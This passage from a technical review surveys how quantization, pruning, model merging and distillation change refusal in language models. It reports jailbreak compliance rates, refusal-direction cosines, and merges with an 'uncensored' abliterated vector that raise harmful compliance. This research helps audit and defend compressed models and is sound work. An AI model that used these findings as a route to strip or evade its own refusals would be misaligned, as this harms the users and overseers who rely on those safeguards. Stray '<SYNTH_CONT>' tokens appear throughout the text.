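| Same error, half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Same error, double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Error values shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | copy unusable | −5.2 |
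| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The shuffled and random errors produce average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error reverses the estimated shift, and adding more of the error increases it. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the particular rounding error, not just on its size.

A first-order approximation accounts for most of this pattern. If g gives the rate at which compliance changes with each weight, then adding a times the error E changes compliance by roughly

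shift ≈ a (g · E)

Setting a to −1 reverses the sign of the shift, and doubling a doubles the shift. For a random E, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so the average over many random errors is near zero, though any single error can still have an effect.

Among the individual controls, one dose of random noise made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled error made it 7.3 points less compliant. The six Llama controls have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real copy about 1.8 standard deviations below their mean. Qwen's real copy is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of its controls. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real copy had already shifted, so these two rounding errors were bound to look unusually strong. Rounding may be no more dangerous than other disturbances of its size, just one more whose effect on refusal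 nobody can predict.

The Llama result is also less clear than the Qwen one. The three Llama copies with shuffled errors shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the shift without shuffling. Shuffling keeps the same error values in each group, so part of the effect may come from those values rather than from which weights they fall on.

The half-size error matters most in practice. It made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed the probabilities it assigned to ordinary text, so a standard check of a compressed model's language ability would probably have missed the change. The number of bits doesn't predict the effect either. Two copies of Qwen both used 5.00 bits per weight, but one round-to-nearest copy shifted by +4.1 points and the Q4_K_M copy by −1.2.

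### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya measured where each copy's internal states lay along the original model's refusal direction just before the copy generated its first token. If this position governs refusal, copies should have moved up the direction when they refuse more than the original and down when they comply more.

The real copies moved as predicted. In the forced start, 4-bit Qwen moved by −0.80 and the copy with the reversed error moved by +0.13. In the free start, 4-bit Llama moved by +0.13 and its reversed copy moved by −0.13. Qwen's movement also grew with the size of the error.

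But the states moved similarly in copies whose compliance had not changed significantly. One Qwen copy with random noise moved by −0.66 and the MXFP4 copy by −0.61, and neither became significantly more compliant. The default 4-bit copy of Qwen moved furthest in the free start, by −1.42, but its compliance there did not change significantly. With Llama, doubling the error had the largest effect on refusal but moved the states in the wrong direction, by −0.33.

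Across all the copies, the rank correlation between movement along the refusal direction and change in compliance was −0.44 for Qwen (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant). In the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, the correlation between retention at the template's last token and lost refusal was −0.87. The two studies' correlations measure different things, and Kaya's copies span a much narrower range of behaviour. Still, they suggest that the refusal direction tracks behaviour less closely after quantization than after fine-tuning.

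### Why audits disagree

Other studies also disagree about whether quantization makes models less safe. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that the best quantization method for one model was the worst for another. The study tested two chat models on 1,067 questions that a careful model would often decline to answer directly. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated safe.

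| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves some sensitive weights unrounded, had no measurable effect on Llama but did more damage to Mistral than any other 4-bit method. Llama was safer when quantized to 2 bits with AQLM than to 4 bits with QUIP#.

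These labels are better supported than most, because five linguists rated the answers of four Llama versions and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time. By the linguists' ratings, unsafe answers rose from 7.4% in the original to 7.8% with QUIK at 4 bits and 13.5% with QUIP# at 2 bits. The 2-bit copy also produced gibberish or repeated text in 6.3% of its answers, up from 0.7%, so its coherence had declined along with its safety.

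*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that quantization consistently made models less safe, and more so in Korean and Arabic than in English. It also cites earlier work in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to jailbreaks. In one study it cites, copies of a model quantized with GPTQ and AWQ resisted attacks developed on other models better than the original did, but were more vulnerable to direct attacks.

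Two studies of the same model can get opposite results. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy hardly changed, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, Kaya used jailbreaks, and they made their copies with different software. Kaya's controls also suggest that each copy has its own rounding error with its own effect. If so, we should expect such disagreements, and an audit of one copy is weak evidence about another copy of the same model, even one with the same number of bits.

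The results are more consistent at very low precision. Refusal in Kadadekar's GGUF copies changed little at 5 bits and above, and the larger changes came at 2 and 3 bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a similar limit when compressing the model's temporary store of attention results instead of its weights. At 2 bits, refusal fell sharply in all the models the paper lists, including some that had been stable at 3.

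### Quantization changes weakly held decisions

Which refusals break is easier to predict than which copies. Suppose m is the score of the best refusing first token minus the score of the best complying one. A positive margin m means that the model starts to refuse. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to this margin, the probability that the decision flips is

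P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

With σ = 1, a refusal with a margin of 0.5 has a 31% chance of flipping, while one with a margin of 3 has about a 0.1% chance.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score answers so that a better one can be chosen during training. Across 30 combinations of model and format, 88.9% to 100% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that 90% of the decisions that changed under Q4_K_M came from the 16.3% of test questions on which one original model was less than 70% confident. However, another 4-bit format changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions that the model had made with at least 90% confidence.

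According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose a different account from a study of 16 language models. On their account, quantization mainly shrinks margins instead of adding noise:

m′ ≈ c m + b

Here c is usually below 1, which shrinks the margin but cannot change its sign, so a decision flips because of the offset b. If c is 0.8 and b is −0.3, a refusal with a margin of 0.3 falls to −0.06 and becomes compliance, while one with a margin of 3 falls to 2.1 and remains a refusal. *Sirius-Tiamat* did not find this shrinkage in its own model, a small classifier. At 5 bits, c was 1.01 and b was −0.10, with substantial noise around the line.

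Noise flips refusal decisions in both directions, while an offset pushes them all the same way. Noise therefore causes little net shift if the original model has about as many borderline refusals as borderline decisions to comply. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found this pattern on tests of social bias, where up to 21% of answers changed between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Llama's shift in Kaya's free start looks more like an offset, because the original complied with 45% of the prompts and probably had borderline decisions on both sides. With plain harmful requests, which most chat models nearly always refuse, even pure noise would lower the refusal rate, because almost every decision it could flip is a refusal.

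Most of this evidence concerns decisions other than refusal. Kaya cites one study of refusal, by Razan and Shivam, which compared the effects of random noise in the weights with those of actual 4-bit rounding error. The original model's weakest refusals were the ones that failed, but rounding broke more of them than expected from the noise results.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that when quantized agents called software tools, almost all their errors in naming a tool were ones the original model had already made occasionally. The model with more errors at full precision also got worse when quantized. If refusal works the same way, the requests most worth retesting in a compressed copy are those the original model only just refuses.

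### How the direction can survive a change in behaviour

Evidence that quantization hardly affects the refusal direction predates Kadadekar's study. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) extracted the direction from 8-bit and AWQ copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all four copies, its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99, and the best direction came from the same layer and token as in the original model. They argue that this is why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones. That argument does not hold in general, because several of Kadadekar's copies kept the direction but lost many of their refusals.

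There are several ways for this to happen. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't change if quantization moves every state by the same vector v:

(mean for harmful + v) − (mean for harmless + v) = mean for harmful − mean for harmless

A uniform shift along the harm direction can change which requests the model answers, even though the direction and d′ stay the same. Suppose harmful requests average 8 along the direction, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. If every state drops by 0.5, a harmful request at 5.3 falls to 4.8 and the model answers it.

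Averaging also hides what happens to individual requests. If some harmful requests move up and others move down by the same amount, the mean stays the same, though the model may now answer the ones that moved down. The layers that turn a state into an answer also have rounding errors, so even an identical state could lead to a different first token.

A cosine above 0.97 also allows more change than it seems to. The new direction can be up to 14° from the original, and at that angle its component perpendicular to the original is nearly a quarter of its length.

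The high cosines are evidence that the signal was not erased. If a model's states no longer differed between harmful and harmless requests, the difference of means would be unlikely to point in nearly the same direction as before. But these studies measured the refusal direction, not the harmfulness direction, and a cosine does not measure the distance between the two groups. The evidence that quantized models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is therefore less direct than the evidence for fine-tuned models.

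### Pruning

Pruning can also be written as W + E, where each entry of E is zero for a weight that stays and minus the old value for a weight that goes. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a common alternative, also considers how large each weight's input usually is. It scores the weight in row i and column j by

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the size of input j over a set of sample texts, and removes the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 with an input of size 4 scores 0.8, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

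Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights of two Llama models. They ran Wanda once with harmful requests and refusals as its sample text and once with everyday instructions. The attack columns give the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse when asked plainly or with a suffix designed to defeat refusal.

| Model | Pruning method | Cosine with original direction | Plain requests | With suffix |
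|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusal data | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, everyday data | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusal data | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, everyday data | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

They conclude that pruned models are less safe because their refusal direction has changed. The table doesn't support this well. Two versions of Llama-2 have nearly the same cosine, 0.35 and 0.34, but one failed to refuse 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. For Llama-3, the version with the higher cosine was less safe.

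Most of the low cosines also have a simpler explanation, which is that the directions being compared came from different tokens. The researchers searched each pruned model for its most effective direction, and in all three pruned versions of Llama-2 they found it at a different token than in the original. Directions from different tokens can be very different even within a single unmodified model. In the Llama-3 version pruned with everyday data, the most effective direction came from the same layer and token as in the original, and the cosine was 0.90. Pruning may therefore turn the refusal direction more than quantization does, but probably by less than a cosine of 0.35 suggests.

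A single direction still controlled refusal in the pruned models, although its orientation had changed. Erasing it made them comply, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili also tried a repair that edits one layer to write more strongly along the original direction. The repair cut the magnitude-pruned Llama-2's failure rate on plain requests by a fifth, which would still leave it at about 48%. Pruning had evidently done more than weaken that direction.

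Their test looked for refusal phrases, so it would count gibberish as a successful attack. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by also asking the judge whether each answer made sense. They pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that takes images as well as text, and tested it on 420 harmful inputs. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

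| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% removed | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% removed | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% removed | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

Refusal declined slowly up to 30% pruning. Between 30% and 50%, it fell by another ten points, but harmful compliance also fell, and incoherent answers rose from 3.8% to 22.0%. The sharp change was therefore mainly a general breakdown rather than a switch from refusing to helping. The unpruned model was already poor at refusing harmful requests, so a better-trained model might behave differently.

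To find the components that refusal depends on, Elluru and colleagues then ranked parts of the network by how strongly each affected the balance between refusing and complying words, and pruned only the top 30. The model still gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% after they pruned random sets of the same size. Refusal in this model seems to depend on many parts at once and can partly do without any one of them.

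Neither pruning study applied a frozen probe to its pruned models, so their results don't show whether pruning erased the harm signal or disconnected it from the model's behavior. A probe at the request's last token would be especially useful at 50% sparsity, where the model loses the ability to write a coherent answer. If the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests, the signal would have survived that loss.

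## Merging

Like quantization and pruning, merging changes a model's weights without further training. The changes come from other fine-tuned models, so the merged model can take on both their skills and any effect their training had on refusal.

### Task-vector arithmetic

The usual arithmetic follows *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which defines a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights:

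task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × task vector 1 + λ₂ × task vector 2

"Base" here means the model that all the parents started from, which is often a chat model with safety training of its own. If both λs are ½, the result is the plain average of the two parents. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula just returns the fine-tuned model. (Folding a LoRA adapter into its own base model is also known as merging, but it involves only one parent.)

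Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that merging works because parent models with the same starting weights have usually moved only a short way from them, so corresponding weights still serve corresponding functions. Interference can still occur when training raised a weight in one parent and lowered it in another.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES, a method that reduces interference in three steps. It first keeps the largest changes in each task vector, by default the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign whose total is larger in magnitude. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. If three parents change a weight by +0.0010, +0.0008 and −0.0030, the negative total is larger, so TIES applies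 −0.0030 and drops the other two changes. A plain average would be −0.0004.

DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), randomly sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which leaves a layer's expected output unchanged. With p = 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. Two parents then both change the same weight only about 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes from supervised fine-tuning with little loss of ability. DARE-TIES adds TIES's sign vote to this random dropping.

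### When one task vector is much larger

Suppose a model has only two weights. One parent changed them by (0.3, 0) and the other by (0, 1.2), so the second task vector is four times as long. Their average, (0.15, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.97 with the longer vector and 0.24 with the shorter one, so the merge moves almost entirely in the second parent's direction.

*DisTaC* (2025) reports that this kind of imbalance harms real merges. Task vectors in its experiments differed in length by a factor of five to seven, and including one long vector reduced accuracy by up to 14% under every merging method tested. *Task Alignment* (2026) tested rescaling the vectors to equal length on vision models and did not find it an effective remedy.

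The smaller vector still contributes 0.15 in the example, half of its original change, and would contribute the same if the other vector were just as short. The average's lopsided direction therefore doesn't by itself explain why plain averaging would lose the smaller parent's skill. If the skill is lost, either half the change is too little to preserve it, or the larger change disrupts it somewhere in the network. TIES, by contrast, keeps only the larger change when two parents move a weight in opposite directions. If the changes are +0.3 and −1.2, it discards the +0.3 completely.

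### Merging a refusal specialist with a harm-classification specialist

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They trained one to label how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 medical prompts from CARES, and the other to refuse jailbreaks, using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They merged the two with equal weights in four ways: a plain average, SLERP (which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line), TIES and DARE-TIES.

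The refusal specialist's task vector was four to five times as long as the other specialist's in every layer, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns come from a second run in which the refusal specialist also had only 9,000 training examples.

| Model | Correct harm labels | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Correct harm labels, equal data | Jailbreaks refused, equal data |
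|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Harm-label specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

In the first run, every merge kept most of the refusal and lost nearly all of the labelling. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the difference in magnitude. When the two parents changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusal specialist's direction prevailed 73.5% of the time, which fits the near-total loss of labelling under TIES and DARE-TIES.

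The second run only partly supports this explanation. Training the refusal model on less data cut the share of its weights that changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%, but three of the four merges were still poor at labelling. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. Its refusal rate and its rate of answering harmless prompts (92.4%) were almost exactly those of the starting model, so this merge seems to have mostly returned to the starting model instead of recovering a balance between the two skills. The smaller dataset also produced a weaker refuser, so the run changed two things at once. Choudhary and colleagues suggest matching the lengths of the original vectors as a cleaner test.

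They also looked for the attention heads that each skill needs. In the first run with DARE-TIES, 60% of the heads needed only for labelling survived, compared with 29% of those needed only for refusal. Yet the merged model refused 85.3% of jailbreaks and could hardly label anything, so the heads that survive evidently don't determine which skill the merged model keeps.

### Why the pattern is reversed

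In the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, the harm signal at the request's last token survived while refusal weakened. In this merge, refusal survived, but what Choudhary and colleagues call recognition collapsed. Part of the reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data teach a model to answer and contain little that would maintain refusal, whereas the larger vector in this merge came from training on refusals.

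The two studies also measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured separation between internal states, much of which probably comes from pretraining. Choudhary and colleagues counted correct labels in the model's written answers. The starting model got only 0.3% of these labels right, so the labelling skill came almost entirely from the smaller task vector. A merge could therefore lose that skill without losing anything the starting model had represented about harm. Refusing a very harmful prompt also counts as a wrong label, so refusals can lower a model's score.

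The merges' behaviour suggests that they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The plain average refused 81.1% of jailbreaks but only 19.0% of harmless prompts, so its internal states must have carried some information about the difference. The result is good evidence that merging can destroy a model's trained ability to grade harm, but not that it erases the internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

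A merge could in principle change one signal without changing the other, because the two are largely separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found this separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, where the cosine between the two signals was 0.16.

### Does ordinary merging weaken refusal?

People more often merge models to add a skill such as mathematics to a chat model than to combine a refusal specialist with a harm classifier. An early paper on the risks of this practice, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones could make the result unsafe. Its remedy was to optimize each merge using synthetic safety data.

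Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested 120 merges. They added either a harmless mathematics vector or the vector of an "uncensored" abliterated model to three chat models, using four methods and five values of λ. They then measured harmful compliance on 400 HarmBench requests, counting an answer only if two judge models both rated it unsafe. The table gives the percentages for plain task arithmetic.

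| Chat model | Added vector | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B | mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

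The uncensored vector raised harmful compliance in all three models. The mathematics vector seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer, but Ma and colleagues traced most of this effect to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. In Mistral, which was already the least likely to refuse, the mathematics vector reduced safety about as much as the uncensored vector did.

All four merging methods gave nearly the same results, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the task vector matters more than the method. But each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve, and plain task arithmetic at λ = 1.0 reproduces the fine-tuned donor. The experiment in effect tests diluted fine-tuning, and its results might not apply to merges of several fine-tuned models.

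In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their own pretrained versions. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2 before instruction tuning and 86.4 after it. A merge with 90% of the weight on the instruction-tuned model scored 58.2, losing about two thirds of that gain. The merged model still followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned one, scoring 76.2% compared with 77.1%. Merging lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its pretrained version's 60.3. Scores for hazardous knowledge changed little in either family.

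These drops are a warning about ToxiGen scores, but Hu and colleagues did not test refusal. The pretrained Gemma and its three nearest merges also all scored 43.2, which would be surprising if the test measured freely written text. The models may have given the same answer to every item.

Merges of many models can have the opposite problem of changing too little. According to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), the task vectors of randomly chosen public models are largely orthogonal, so averaging them mostly cancels them out. The average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1/√n as long as each one, or a third as long when nine models are merged. The merged model then stays close to the starting model that the others were fine-tuned from. That should help preserve refusal if the starting model was a chat model, but if the fine-tuned models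 each acquired their safety training separately, merging would dilute it.

Merging can also improve safety. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) merged models specialized in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its merging method balanced the three goals 2% to 5% better than training one model on mixed data. This comparison doesn't measure refusal separately. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges only selected layers to preserve safety after fine-tuning. When Ma and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen and the uncensored vector at λ = 0.6, it dropped the donor's changes in 57 of 339 layers, and harmful compliance fell from 46.0% to 16.5%.

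Ma and colleagues' own repair removes the part of a task vector that lies in a "safety subspace", which they estimate from the weight difference between a chat model and its abliterated copy. The repair reduced the same merge's harmful compliance to 18.2%, but it removed nearly all of the donor, because 99% of the donor's vector, measured by squared length, lay in that subspace. A different uncensored model, made by further training, had an overlap of only 0.1%, about the same as a harmless skill. Merging it raised harmful compliance to 47%, and the repair lowered this only to 45%. Neither the repair nor an overlap check reliably catches a donor that lost its refusals by a method other than abliteration.

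### What frozen probes could show

None of these merging studies measured harm separation in the merged models' internal states. They tested answers, and some also compared weights. Still, we can work out roughly what a frozen probe would read. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors gives internal states close to the sum of the states that each vector gives on its own. If the same holds for an equal average, a merged state is about halfway between the parents' states for the same request, and a linear probe's score is

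score on merge ≈ ½ (score on parent 1) + ½ (score on parent 2)

where all three scores come from the same frozen probe. Suppose a probe fitted on parent 1 gives harmful requests a mean of 8 there and harmless ones 0, with a threshold of 4. On parent 2, the same probe gives 1 and −3. The merge would then have means of 4.5 and −1.5. The gap is still 6, but the harmful mean is only just above the threshold. *MAGIC* (2025) gives a further reason to expect such shifts, since merging changes the size of a model's internal features relative to those of the specialist.

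The same approximation suggests that harm separation should survive a merge between a pretrained model and its chat version. In three of the four families that Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction turned by at most 39° between the two. If the gap is equally large in both models, an equal merge at 39° would keep 94% of it (cos(39°/2)) along the merged model's own best direction, and 89% along the direction of a frozen probe from the chat model. For Gemma-3, where the direction turned by 73°, it would keep 80% and 65%. Retention would also depend on how the spread of the scores changed.

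Testing a merged model with frozen probes from both parents would be more informative than measuring its refusal rate alone. If the model had stopped refusing but both probes still separated harmful from harmless requests, that would be good evidence that its harm signal had been disconnected from refusal. If both probes failed, the next step would be to refit a probe on the merged model.

A probe that detects harm in a merged model could not show which parent the signal came from, because the parents share a starting model that probably already had it. It also would not show that the merged model refuses, as with abliterated models. For the merges of Choudhary and colleagues, a probe that only separates harmful from harmless would also miss the lost skill. Detecting that skill would require a probe for the four harm levels, fitted on the harm-label specialist and compared with one fitted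 on the starting model.

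## Distillation

When a student model learns from its teacher's written answers, distillation works like supervised fine-tuning, in that training raises the probability of each token the teacher wrote. Learning from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead pulls the student towards the teacher's whole distribution at every position. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

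KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A teacher model's probabilities carry more information than its text. For a borderline request, a teacher might give "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Sorry" 0.35. If the written answer opens with "Sure", only a student trained on the probabilities learns that the teacher nearly refused. Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so their students have to learn from text.

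The effect of distillation on safety also depends on whether the student starts as an aligned model or a base model. An aligned student already refuses harmful requests, and distillation can overwrite that behavior. A base model has had no safety training, so it must learn most of its refusals from the teacher's data. For example, DeepSeek trained its distilled reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from base models, using 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1 and no reinforcement learning.

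The distilled models only partly learned to refuse. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, gave three of them 50 plainly worded harmful requests and got unsafe answers to between 36% and 60%. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal in the eight-billion-parameter Llama version can depend on the first sentence of its written reasoning. The paper suggests that a student imitating reasoning may learn its form without its function. This dependence on the first sentence also complicates measurement, because researchers usually look for the tendency to refuse at the template's last token, before that sentence is written.

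### Harmless tasks and the chat template

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three aligned student models on everyday instructions from the Dolly dataset. Each student had a larger teacher from its own family, for example Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The loss weighted Dolly's reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. Some students were trained with their normal chat template and others with a plain format without control tokens, but the safety tests used the chat template for all of them.

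The table shows harmful compliance in percent on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request. The last column is for students trained without a teacher, on Dolly's answers in the chat template.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
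| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

On AdvBench, whose requests are blunter, no distilled student complied with more than 6%. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both benchmarks, training on Dolly's answers without a teacher did as much damage as distillation, so much of the damage looks like the ordinary effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. The teacher seems to have added most to the Llama student's HarmBench score, which was 39.8%. That figure may be unusually high, since the score was only about 26% when Budathoki and colleagues used two other distillation losses.

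They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. When they tested this by giving the student and teacher different templates, harmful compliance stayed within about 2 points of its original level, whichever of the two used the chat template. It rose most when both used it, but Llama's HarmBench score also rose by about 18 points when neither did. These results don't show that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. Matching templates may let the student learn more from the teacher, and because this comparison gives only safety scores, the mismatched students may have learned little from the teacher at all.

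Fine-tuning may also have weakened the teachers' refusal. Budathoki and colleagues describe the teachers as fine-tuned, and they found that fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on Dolly in the chat template raises its SORRY-Bench compliance from 12.1% to 46.4%. If that model taught the Gemma student, the student could have inherited some of its loss of refusal.

Training students in the plain format may mostly shift the damage to that format rather than prevent it. Budathoki and colleagues tested the same students in the plain format. Among those trained in it, SORRY-Bench compliance had risen from 35% to 51% for Llama, from 20% to 41% for Gemma and from 45% to 58% for Qwen.

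They also computed a refusal direction for each model, as the difference between its mean states for SORRY-Bench and Dolly prompts. The table shows the cosine between the distilled student's direction and the original student's, and the share of the original gap that remained along the distilled student's own direction. The last column multiplies the two to give a rough estimate of the gap along the original direction, assuming both figures describe the same layer.

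| Student | Training format | Cosine with original | Gap along own direction | Gap along original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | chat | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | plain | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | chat | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | plain | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | chat | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | plain | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Distillation in the chat template clearly changed this direction more. But the gap is not divided by the spread of the states, so it does not measure retention. The Dolly prompts also came from the dataset the students had trained on, which could have moved their states for reasons unrelated to refusal. Students whose geometry changed more did not always lose more refusal. Llama's geometry changed least, yet its HarmBench compliance rose most. Budathoki and colleagues did not separately measure harmfulness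 at the request's last token, so their results cannot show whether distillation erased the harm signal or disconnected it from refusal.

A small causal test on 40 harmful prompts suggests that refusal still depended on the direction in at least two of the chat-template students. Erasing the direction raised harmful compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. In Llama, compliance fell, but only because erasing it made nine of the 40 answers incoherent.

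### Safe answers that make students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stay safe when trained on a safe teacher's answers. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 safety-test prompts in ten languages and used them to train three aligned students with LoRA. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful multilingual prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. The last column of the table shows students trained only on the teacher's simple refusals.

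| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after, all answers | Unsafe after, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

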